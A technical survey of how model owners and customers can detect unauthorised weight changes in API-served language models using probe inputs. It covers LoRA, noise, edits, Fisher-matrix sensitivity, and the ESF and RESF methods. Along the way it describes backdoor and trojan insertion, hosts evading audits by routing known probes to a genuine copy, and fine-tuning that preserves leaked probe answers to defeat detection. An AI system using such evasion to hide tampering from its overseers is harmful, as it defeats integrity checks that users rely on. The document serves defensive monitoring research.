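# Detecting unauthorised weight changes in deployed language models with probe inputs

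## What has to be detected, and what the checker can see

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Few organisations own the hardware to run a large model, so most people use one through an API (application programming interface), sending queries to a company that keeps the weights on its own machines. Whoever controls those machines can alter the weights. Users cannot inspect the weights, so they have to detect an unauthorised change from the model's responses alone.

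*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which an owner trains a model and uploads it to a cloud provider, which opens it to users. Later the owner wants to know whether the provider is still serving the same weights. The provider may have substituted a compressed version to save money, or an attacker may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on poisoned data so that it misbehaves when a secret trigger appears but otherwise passes ordinary benchmarks. The owner still has the original and can send the same inputs to it and to the deployed model.

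A probe is an input sent to check whether the deployed weights have changed, and a probe set is the group of probes used in one check. The reference model is the trusted copy, or a record of its responses, and the deployed model is the model behind the API. A modification is any change to the deployed weights relative to the reference, and it is unauthorised if the owner did not approve it. Hu and colleagues write the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the deployed weights θ equal the original weights θ₀, or θ = θ₀ + Δ for some nonzero change Δ that the checker does not know in advance.

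### From input to response

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses a table, the embedding matrix, to replace each token with a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vectors passed between layers are called hidden states, or activations. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks consist mostly of weight matrices. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the small open model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, four in attention and three in the MLP, or 196 in all.

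After the last layer the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or the server sets. If there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 1, the likelier token gets 73% of the probability at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. The server draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Because of this random draw, called sampling, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines it at T = 1, so that it doesn't depend on the temperature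 the server uses for sampling.

### Adapters, noise and localised edits

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way: freeze the original weights and train a small addition beside them. For a weight matrix W with n_out rows and n_in columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has n_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and n_in columns, and r, the rank, is small. The adapter therefore has r(n_in + n_out) parameters, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, against n_in × n_out for the full matrix. With r = 16 and a 4096 by 4096 matrix that makes 131,072 parameters against 16,777,216, or one for every 128.

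An operator can keep B and A separate from W while the model runs or merge them into it, as *DAgent* (2025) describes. Merging adds the product BA, a 4096 by 4096 matrix, to W. This generally changes all 16.8 million entries, though in a pattern that 131,072 numbers can describe. Operators also tend to attach adapters to several matrices at once. The rank-16 adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cover all 196 matrices of the Qwen model, whereas Chauvin and colleagues attached their rank-8 test adapters only to the attention matrices.

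Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the changes have no pattern. Hardly anyone would do this to a production model on purpose, but it is useful for calibrating a detector because the tester can set the size of the change with σ alone. TinyChange, a benchmark by Chauvin and colleagues, contains 58 altered variants of each model it covers, including noise variants with σ from 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) to 1.

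A localised edit changes only one layer, matrix or row and leaves all other weights bit-for-bit identical. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists editing methods such as ROME among the ways to alter a trained model. These methods rewrite a stored factual association directly in the weights. In a model with eight billion weights, an edit to one row of 4,096 weights changes about one weight in two million.

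### What a file hash settles

A checker who can read the weight file can use a cryptographic hash, which is much simpler than probes. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a short number, and changing even one bit of the file in practice changes that number. The hash therefore detects an adapter merged into the file, noise of any size and the smallest localised edit. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard built on this. The publisher lists every file of the model with its hash and signs the list, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released. This check is enough if the checker also trusts that the running process loaded those files and nothing else.

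That trust in the running process matters because the weights in a server's memory can differ from those on its disk. SGLang's *Native APIs*, part of the documentation of a widely used serving program, describes a command that replaces a running model's weights from disk without a restart, provided that the new weights have the same architecture and size. SGLang can also take new weights as arrays already in memory, in which case there may be no file to hash. Another serving program, vLLM, can load a LoRA adapter into a live server, though its developers warn of the security risks and advise against using the feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Loading an adapter this way doesn't change the original file, so the file still has the correct hash while the server computes with W + BA.

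With only an API, the checker cannot read the weight file. A provider can quote the original file's hash while running any model, since the hash is a fixed number that anyone can copy. Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation are meant to tie the provider's claim to the computation it actually runs. However, *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for hosted models and found none of this type that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

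A hash is in one respect stricter than any comparison of responses. If someone reordered the units inside an MLP block and rearranged the neighbouring matrices to match, the file would change but the responses would stay the same apart from rounding. A comparison through an API tests for equal behaviour. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states this as the hypothesis that the provider's model and the promised one give the same distribution of outputs for every prompt. Zhou and colleagues relax this and allow the two distributions to differ by up to a tolerance ε on each prompt in the customer's workload. An owner who cares about behaviour loses little by using either definition. The practical difficulty is that a probe set contains only a few prompts, and a modification may leave the responses to those almost unchanged.

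### Access levels

The most restricted kind of access is text in and text out. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes this kind of access. The client chooses the prompts, the temperature and the length limit, reads the returned text, and can use at most a few hundred output tokens on an audit. Each response is one random draw, so small shifts are hard to see. If a modification narrows the gap between the two leading logits from 1.0 to 0.9, the more likely token's probability falls from 73.1% to 71.1%. At temperature zero the text does not change, and at temperature 1 a checker would need several thousand responses to detect the difference reliably.

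Log-probabilities directly show the same shift, from −0.313 to −0.341, in a single response, provided the unmodified model varies by less than that from run to run. Most services do not return them. Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 of the most likely tokens. An earlier survey of individual providers by Cai and colleagues, in March 2025, found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Together.ai and Cohere for only one token, and Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock for none.

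A provider can also change these terms without notice, and a probe set that depends on one feature of the interface can then stop working. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which made one-token checks by that route impossible. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the change happened within a single hour.

Some servers accept embeddings in place of text. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the caller supplies a matrix with one row per position and one column per dimension of the model's hidden vectors, and the rows need not correspond to any real token. A checker can therefore choose from a far wider range of inputs than a vocabulary allows. Public services rarely offer this option. The operator must switch it on, and the developers recommend it only for trusted users because input of the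 wrong shape can crash the engine. NVIDIA documents the same route for its Dynamo serving software, where such input skips both the tokenizer and the embedding layer. A check that uses only embedding input would therefore miss a modification confined to the token look-up.

Hidden states give a checker more information than any other output short of the weights. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) recognises adapters that specialise a model for harmful uses, without generating any harmful output, by feeding the model Gaussian noise and reading its intermediate activations. A checker can normally get these activations only by running the model on its own hardware or from a cooperative host, which it must then trust to report them honestly. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers attackers who alter the computation but keep the last layer's activations nearly unchanged, so that a check of the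 largest values in that layer will pass.

The quality of the reference matters as much as the interface. An owner has the weights and can compute which inputs produce the largest change in output when the weights change slightly. Hu and colleagues assume the checker has full access to the original model while building probes but sees only text from the deployed model. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model does not have the weights and needs a different reference. *One Token Is Enough* uses the vendor's own API as the trusted reference when auditing a third party that resells the model. A customer can also record responses now and compare them with later ones, but cannot tell whether the model had already changed before the first recording.

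### Who might change the weights

A dishonest host usually wants to save money. It is the hardest party to catch altering a model because it controls the whole path from query to response. It can recognise known audit prompts and send them to a genuine copy while serving the altered one to everyone else, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. *One Token Is Enough* considers a harder case, in which the provider imitates the genuine model's answer distributions on prompts it has never seen. Against such a host, probes have to stay secret or look like ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues leave theirs with a trusted third party, but acknowledge that an adversary may still try to obtain them or construct its own.

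An intruder may have altered the weights without controlling the rest of the service. *TensorCommitments* lists compromised serving nodes, malicious fine-tuning and code injected into the inference software as realistic ways to do this. A poisoned checkpoint or adapter from an outside supplier has the same effect. A careless operator may also load the wrong adapter or ship a bad update, and has no reason to hide it from a probe. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a user's message. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The same people could have changed the weights, although they did not in these cases.

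It is uncertain how often deployed weights change without announcement. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. Their method detects any systematic shift in the output, including shifts caused by new serving software or hardware, so the 37 may include cases where the weights stayed the same. In one case only the decoded tokens changed and the probabilities did not, which suggests a change to the tokenizer. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply.

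### Ownership fingerprints and replaced models

Much of the literature on "fingerprinting" language models deals with a different problem, which is how to tell whether a suspect model descends from one that somebody else owns. A thief will probably fine-tune or compress a stolen model before offering it as a new one, so evidence of ownership has to survive such changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, judge methods by whether they still work after changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) sets three requirements for a fingerprint: it can be implanted, it can be recovered from responses alone, and it is robust to common transformations.

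After light fine-tuning, an ownership test should still report a match, but an integrity test should report a change. A prompt whose response barely changes under fine-tuning therefore works very well for showing that one model derives from another, but is nearly useless as an integrity probe. Hu and colleagues also call their integrity probes fingerprints, so the word alone does not show whether a method relies on responses that survive fine-tuning or responses that change with it.

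Replacement by another model is also a separate problem, though the boundary is less clear. Cai and colleagues count smaller models, models from other families, quantised copies and fine-tuned variants as substitutes for the promised model. The last two are modifications under the definition used here, because they start from the reference weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses replacement in the strict sense, testing 16 models from 10 families for complete substitution and for mixed routing, in which only some queries go to the substitute.

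Text generated from ordinary prompts has been enough to tell different models apart, but it has given almost no sign of quantisation, even though quantisation altered every weight. Cai and colleagues report that an earlier text classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. They then trained classifiers of the same kind to separate four models from their quantised copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

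## Why some inputs react to a weight change and others do not

Inputs differ widely in sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. A checker who chooses sensitive inputs can therefore detect weight changes much better than one who sends ordinary prompts. The idea of searching for sensitive inputs comes from work on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, and is about seven years older than its use on language models.

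### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud service and can afterwards only send it images. Write the classifier as f(W, x), where W is the set of weights of interest and x is the image. If someone changes W by Δw, the customer wants the image for which f(W + Δw, x) differs most from f(W, x), but does not know Δw. For a small change, output number i moves by about gᵢᵀΔw. This is the dot product of Δw with the gradient gᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂W, which lists how fast that output changes with each weight. He and colleagues therefore looked for images with large gradients and defined the sensitivity of an image as

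S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

This is the sum of the squared rates of change over every output and every weight in W.

Using the size of the gradient instead of the dot product ignores the direction of the weight change. The squared movement of one output is ‖g‖²‖Δw‖²cos²φ, where g is the gradient, Δw is the weight change and φ is the angle between them, so even a very large gradient produces no movement if the change is at right angles to it. S(x) is a fair guide when changes point in random directions, because cos²φ then has the same average for every image, but an attacker's changes are not random.

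To find a sensitive image, the researchers started from a natural photograph and used projected gradient ascent. The program calculates how S changes with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises S, and clips their values to the range 0 to 255. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, but stops early if the image drifts too far from the original, so that the provider cannot easily recognise it as a test. The researchers included only the last layer's weights in W, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. The objective therefore did not reward sensitivity to earlier layers.

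A single image cannot test every weight. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative. The neuron's outgoing weights are then multiplied by zero, so changing them does not affect the result for that image. He and colleagues therefore generated 100 candidate images and repeatedly picked the one that activated the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons in a face recogniser, leaving the outgoing weights of the other 800 untested.

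They tried the method on several kinds of modification. A trojan made the face recogniser identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person. Two poisoning attacks made a road-sign classifier misread stop signs, either as any other sign or specifically as a 100 km/h speed limit. A compression attack stored a classifier of small photographs at 8 bits per weight instead of 32. A detection meant that the top label changed on at least one image in the set. The conference version of the work, He, Zhang and Lee, in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), gives the share of trials in which the images missed the modification:

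| Modification | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in face recogniser | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign misread as speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 8-bit compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Reducing the miss rate to 1% took 77 ordinary images for the speed-limit attack and 126 for compression, compared with 2 and 8 sensitive samples, respectively. The 2018 version also included a test with random changes, in which the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to some of the weights in a single-layer network. They detected more than 95% of the changes when 1% of the weights were altered.

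The customer exposed the trojan without knowing that glasses were its trigger, so the test images did not need to show them. Installing a trojan alters weights that also affect the outputs for other images, and the output for a sensitive image can change as a result. This is the main reason to hope that probes can reveal a hidden backdoor in a language model too. The detection rates come from 10,000 repetitions on a few modified networks, so they don't estimate how often the method would detect an unfamiliar kind of change.

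He and colleagues claimed that their method guarantees zero false alarms, because an unmodified classifier always returns the same label for the same image, so any difference proves a modification. Hu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for language models, which sample their output.

### Samples beside the decision boundary

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is designed to let people build a check without the original weights. Because they cannot compute gradients, the method uses images close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's predicted label switches from one class to another.

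The samples come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The program starts with a real image and searches for the smallest change to its code that makes the classifier label the rebuilt image differently. It then applies many random changes of about that size to the code. Some of the resulting images fall just inside the classifier's decision boundary and others just outside it, and the program keeps those that look natural. The search needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

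Wang and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks. Two samples detected over 93% of the modified handwritten-digit classifiers, 97.9% of the small-photograph classifiers and almost 100% of the face classifiers. Five samples detected all of them. The researchers also pruned classifiers, setting between 15% and 24% of the weights to zero and retraining the rest. Two samples detected about 97% to 99% of these, and five detected all. Samples closer to the decision boundary detected more modifications. A single sample detected 65% when the random disturbances had the narrowest spread and only 30% when they had the widest.

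On compressed classifiers of small photographs, Wang and colleagues report 98% detection with two of their samples, against 84.4% with two sensitive samples. They suggest that pruning removes weights with low activation, and that gradient-based samples also rely on activation, so they are least sensitive to the weights that pruning removes. This fits the argument about angles but remains unproven, and the pruning in these experiments removed the smallest weights regardless of activation. The 84.4% also matches the figure He and colleagues obtained with two samples against 8-bit compression. If Wang and colleagues took it from there, the two methods were not tested on the same modified model.

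### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

A language model predicting the next token is a classifier with one label for every token in its vocabulary. The difference is that a checker with text-only access sees a random draw from the probabilities instead of the top label. A good probe is then one for which the reference and deployed models have probabilities that are easy to tell apart by sampling. The usual measure of this is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

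D(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability that the reference model assigns to token y after the input, and q(y) is the probability that the deployed model assigns to it. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

The KL divergence D of p from q determines about how many tokens a checker needs to tell the two apart. If the checker draws tokens from p, each token raises the natural log of the odds in favour of p over q by D on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about ln(100)/D, or 4.6/D, tokens. Hu and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem on the most powerful statistical tests, to show that the best probe for a fixed modification is the input with the largest KL divergence.

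A checker who doesn't know the modification cannot compute D, but can work out how D depends on it. As before, θ₀ stands for the reference model's weights, of which there are d, and Δ for the changes to them. For small changes,

D ≈ ½ ΔᵀF(x)Δ

where Δᵀ is Δ written as a row, and F(x) is a table of d by d numbers called the Fisher information matrix of the input x. Its entries are

F_ij(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) · ∂ln p(y|x)/∂θᵢ · ∂ln p(y|x)/∂θⱼ

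Here p(y|x) is the probability of token y after input x, and each derivative is the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with one weight. D is zero when Δ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no term proportional to Δ. Halving a small modification therefore divides D by four and quadruples the number of samples required.

Multiplying out the expression gives it a simpler meaning. ΔᵀF(x)Δ is the average, over the tokens the model might produce, of the squared change in log-probability. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, take this one step further by using the fact that a softmax produces the probabilities. Let J be the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so that JΔ lists the amount by which the modification moves each logit. Their result is equivalent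 to

D ≈ Var(JΔ) / (2T²)

where T is the temperature and Var is the variance of those movements across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. If a modification raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change. The variance is also close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. An input therefore reacts strongly when at least two tokens have a real chance of appearing and the modification moves their logits by different amounts.

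### Sensitive in one direction, insensitive in another

Suppose a model has only two weights. The Fisher matrix has 100 and 0 on its diagonal for input A, and 1 and 1 for input B. All other entries are zero. If someone changes the first weight by 0.1, D is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so A is the better probe, with a D 100 times larger. If someone changes the second weight by 0.1, D is 0 for A and still 0.005 for B. To the accuracy of this approximation, no number of samples from A would reveal the second change, even though A is far more sensitive overall.

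The natural overall score is the trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries: 100 for A and 2 for B. The trace divided by the number of weights equals the average of ΔᵀF(x)Δ over all directions for a change of length 1. The trace is a sensible score for someone who knows nothing about Δ, and Hu and colleagues' RESF method tries to raise it, though they compute a substitute that takes less computation. An input with a high trace responds well on average over random directions, but isn't guaranteed to respond to any particular modification.

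The problem is much more severe in a real model than in the two-weight case. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one next-token distribution has 149,999 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The Fisher matrix of one input, F(x), can therefore be sensitive to at most 149,999 independent directions of weight change. If the model has eight billion weights, more than 99.99% of the independent directions have no effect on F(x). If only two tokens have an appreciable probability, there is in practice one sensitive direction, the gradient of the gap between their logits.

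Chauvin and colleagues show that when two or more tokens tie, the completely insensitive directions form an exceptional set, so a random change to all the weights almost certainly has some component along the sensitive directions. This is reassuring for Gaussian noise, but the component may be very small, and people who modify models don't choose directions at random. In an extreme case, the edit changes only the embedding of a single token. If the probe doesn't contain that token and the model uses a separate matrix to compute its output logits, the response cannot change, however large the edit is.

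A probe set should therefore contain inputs whose gradients point in different directions. He and colleagues used an early version of this idea for image classifiers, choosing inputs that together activate many neurons. In Chauvin and colleagues' experiments on language models, sampling five prompts 10 times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

### A two-token example

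Suppose that only two tokens are possible after a certain prompt and that a modification changes the gap between their logits by 0.05. If p is the probability of the first token, the variance formula becomes

D ≈ p(1 − p) × 0.05² / (2T²)

At a tie, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is at its maximum, 0.25. At T = 1, this gives a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The table applies the rule ln(100)/D to this case and three others.

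| Gap between the logits | Temperature | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00002 | 200,000 |
| Near 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000006 | 800,000 |

When the logit gap between the top two tokens is 4, the likelier token already has 98% of the probability, and a shift of 0.05 takes about 14 times as many samples to detect as it does at a near-tie. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the shift 10 times larger relative to the temperature, so the near-tie needs about 100 times fewer samples. But the lower temperature makes the shift harder to detect on a prompt with a gap of 1, because the second token then appears only about once in 22,000 draws. At T = 1, the same prompt would need only about 19,000 samples.

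Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, detectability disappears if a single token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, detectability grows without limit, except for changes in the insensitive directions. They call inputs with such ties border inputs. When two tokens tie, the unmodified model returns each one half of the time, while at a low enough temperature even a slight modification makes it return the same one every time. The unmodified model has a 1 in 128 chance of returning one particular token seven times in a row, so a handful of queries is enough to detect the change.

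Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits on live services, although ties between real numbers should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs. If the gap between the top two logits is larger than those variations, the model's answer at temperature zero is constant. A shift of 0.05 in a logit is then visible only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens.

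At T = 1, the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. If the service returns both log-probabilities, one query is again enough, as long as the gap varies by much less than 0.05 between runs of the unmodified model. It then matters little whether the two tokens are nearly tied. The top token's log-probability alone is a poor guide when the gap is 4, because the weight change moves it by less than 0.001.

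These sample counts are order-of-magnitude estimates. The rule ln(100)/D describes average odds and ignores random variation in the samples. Under the approximation that Chauvin and colleagues use, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 1% miss rate needs about 10.8/D samples, or 35,000 in the first row instead of 15,000. Even this larger count assumes that the checker knows the reference probabilities exactly and knows which shift to look for. A real checker knows neither, but can combine evidence from several prompts.

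### Weight changes that no response can reveal

Reordering the units of an MLP block is not the only modification that leaves every response as it was. Attention allows others. Leaving out some details, an attention head computes

A · X · W_V · W_O

X holds one vector for each position in the text. The value matrix W_V converts these into new vectors, the attention weights A mix them across positions, and the output matrix W_O converts the result back. Replacing W_V with W_V·R and W_O with R⁻¹·W_O, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the output unchanged because R and R⁻¹ cancel in the product. For example, doubling every entry of W_V and halving every entry of W_O has no effect on the output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives this as a lemma and concludes that the attention output can determine only the product W_V·W_O, not the two matrices separately.

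If a head uses value vectors with 128 entries, R contains 16,384 numbers, and almost any choice of them works. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that each head can have its own change of basis and that heads can swap places, as long as their blocks of the output matrix move with them. In many recent models several heads share one value matrix, and *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that the change still cancels if all of those heads undo the same R.

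Other parts of the network allow similar changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes multiplying a head's query weights by a positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number. The head computes its attention pattern from the products of query and key vectors, so the two changes cancel. This works even with rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order that rules out most other changes of basis for queries and keys. The same rescaling works between two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of Llama-style models. In a LoRA adapter, BA equals (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible M, so two adapter files can contain entirely different numbers and still add the same matrix to the model.

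A very small step Δ along one of these families gives ΔᵀF(x)Δ = 0 for every input x, where F(x) is the Fisher matrix. Adding more probes can therefore help detect a change in a direction that one input misses, but not a change along these families.

The cancellation is exact in algebra, but a computer stores weights with limited precision. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* warns that a general change of basis can alter the rounding when the new matrices are converted back to their stored format. A probe very close to a tie might react to this difference. Doubling and halving avoids the problem because binary floating-point numbers store a factor of two in the exponent, so no rounding occurs unless a value becomes too large or too small to represent.

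These changes also show that the trace and other scores based on gradient size depend partly on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model's weights. After someone doubles W_V and halves W_O, the gradient with respect to W_V is half as large and the gradient with respect to W_O is twice as large. Suppose the squared gradients for one prompt were 8 for W_V and 1 for W_O, a total of 9, and those for a second prompt were 1 and 4, a total of 5. After the change, the first prompt scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the second scores 0.25 + 16 = 16.25, so the ranking reverses although the model behaves exactly as before. *Same Function, Different Gradients* makes this point about gradient norms and rankings in general. The KL divergence for a specific modification stays the same, provided that the modification is also rewritten in the new weights.

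Probes can at best identify the function a model computes. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to identify this function if the network has q adjustable weights and is built from smooth (analytic) functions. If two such networks agree exactly on all those inputs, they agree on every input. For a model with eight billion weights, that means 16 billion probes, each with an exact numerical output. Access to hidden states can reduce the number sharply. For fully connected networks with suitable activation functions, Sarangi and colleagues show that slightly more probes than the width of the widest layer are enough for almost all settings of the weights.

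No finite set of probes is enough to identify every ReLU network, because three neurons can produce a small bump that is nonzero only between the probes. Many current language models use smooth activations, for which a finite set could be enough. However, the theorem supporting this concerns inputs drawn from a continuous space. Prompts made of vocabulary tokens occupy only isolated points in that space, so the theorem offers no guarantee for them.

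## Building probes from ordinary tokens

A token probe consists of ordinary vocabulary tokens, so a checker can send it through any text interface. ESF and RESF, two methods from overlapping teams of researchers, construct these probes using the reference model's weights. B3IT finds its probes by querying the service, so it doesn't need the weights.

### ESF: a list of expected tokens

*ESF* (Efficient Sensitive Fingerprinting; Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is meant for an owner who still has the weights and builds the probes from them. A trusted third party then gives the probes to users, who see only text. *ESF* also assumes that users have the model's tokenizer, which they need to split the returned text into the tokens that the model produced.

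Like the sensitive samples for image classifiers, an ESF probe should have a large gradient with respect to the weights. Searching for one directly means differentiating twice, once to get the gradient and once more to see how it changes with the input. This is slow and takes a lot of memory in a large model. Bai and colleagues avoid it by looking only at the last step of the computation, where the logits are

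z = Wh + b

Here h is the vector that leaves the penultimate layer, W is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary V, and b is a constant vector. The derivative of a token's logit with respect to its own row of W is h, and its derivative with respect to every other row is zero. Summing the squares over all |V| tokens and taking the square root gives

‖∂z/∂W‖ = √|V| · ‖h‖

The vocabulary stays the same, so the prompt with the longest h also has the largest gradient for the output matrix. Bai and colleagues argue that sensitivity to the other layers also rises with the length of h.

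The formula describes how far the logits move, but adding the same amount to every logit does not change the response, however long h is. Llama and Qwen models also normalise h just before the output matrix, which limits its length whatever the prompt. The evidence for this objective therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

The search starts from random text and repeatedly moves its embeddings in the direction that lengthens h. The paper does not say how the optimised embeddings become tokens again. The researchers made 2,500 candidates for each model and kept the 500 most sensitive. On two H20 GPUs, one probe for Llama 3 8B took about 5 minutes, compared with 17 minutes when they used the gradient for all layers.

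For each probe, the owner records the 50 tokens that the reference model is most likely to produce first. The checker sends the probe to the deployed model and flags a modification if the first token of the answer is not on the list. If the checker uses several probes, one unlisted first token is enough to flag a modification.

ESF picks the first probe in a set at random, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose h is farthest from that of the nearest probe already in the set. This is meant to make the probes react to different weights.

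Bai and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instruction examples, changing either all the weights, only the last three layers or only a LoRA adapter. In the backdoor versions, 500 of the examples contained a trigger that taught the model to give a particular wrong answer. They also quantised each model to 8 and to 4 bits.

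A single probe detected between 43.4% of modifications (Qwen 7B at 8 bits) and 100% (Llama 3 8B with all weights fine-tuned). Sets of five detected at least 99.2% in every case. Ordinary text works far less well, and Cai and colleagues' classifiers could hardly recognise quantised models from it. The 43.4% rate also shows how unstable Qwen 7B is on these prompts. To produce an unlisted token that often, the 8-bit model must on average give 43.4% of its probability to tokens outside the original's 50 most likely.

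Choosing probes that are far apart improves detection considerably. On Qwen 0.5B with a backdoor trained into the last three layers, one probe detected 47.6% of the modifications. Two probes that failed independently of each other would detect 1 − 0.524², or 72.5%. Two randomly chosen probes detected only 61.6%, so they tended to miss the same modifications. Two probes chosen for distance detected 88.2%, so one often detected modifications that the other missed.

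A false alarm is impossible if the server samples only from the 50 most likely tokens and computes the same probabilities as the reference. Bai and colleagues found no false alarms in three such settings. When the server could sample from up to 100 tokens, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one probe and 2.8% with five. These figures don't fit the stated rule, because the first of the five probes is random and should produce a rate of about 11.2% by itself, and the other four can only add alarms. If the probes were independent, the rate with five would be 45%.

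In the same experiment, detection of a LoRA backdoor with one probe fell from 98.8% to 62.2% as the server widened its sampling from 10 tokens to 100. This drop is also puzzling, because wider sampling should make tokens outside the fixed list of 50 more common. The paper explains neither result, so an owner who adopts ESF should measure false alarms at the settings the server uses.

An attacker who obtains the probes can defeat the check. Bai and colleagues gave a simulated attacker half of the probe pool and fine-tuned the model while preserving its responses to those probes. Detection with a single leaked probe fell to 0%, while the other half of the pool became only slightly less effective.

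The probes are also easy to recognise as unnatural text. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, averaged about 20 for short pieces of ordinary instructions and 5.6 million for ESF probes. Changing the objective to keep the prompt close to its original text reduced the probes' perplexity to 66, but detection fell to 27.6% with one probe and 93.4% with five.

### RESF: sensitive prompts with predictable answers

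RESF (Regularized-Entropy-Sensitive Fingerprinting), by Hu and colleagues, makes the same assumptions about access. Its objective uses the entropy of the next token:

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when two tokens share the probability equally, and it can be higher when more tokens are plausible. RESF searches for the prompt that maximises

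J(x) = S(x) − λH(x), with S(x) = ‖∇_θ H(x)‖

S(x) measures how quickly the entropy changes with the weights θ, and the positive number λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term favours prompts whose output entropy changes when the weights are modified, and the second favours prompts that the reference model answers with near certainty, so that any other answer is unusual.

Entropy is a single number, so one backward pass through the model gives its gradient, whereas the exact trace of the Fisher matrix needs one for every token in the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that a large S(x) implies a large trace. A slightly tighter form of their inequality is

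S(x)² ≤ Var(ln p) · Tr F(x)

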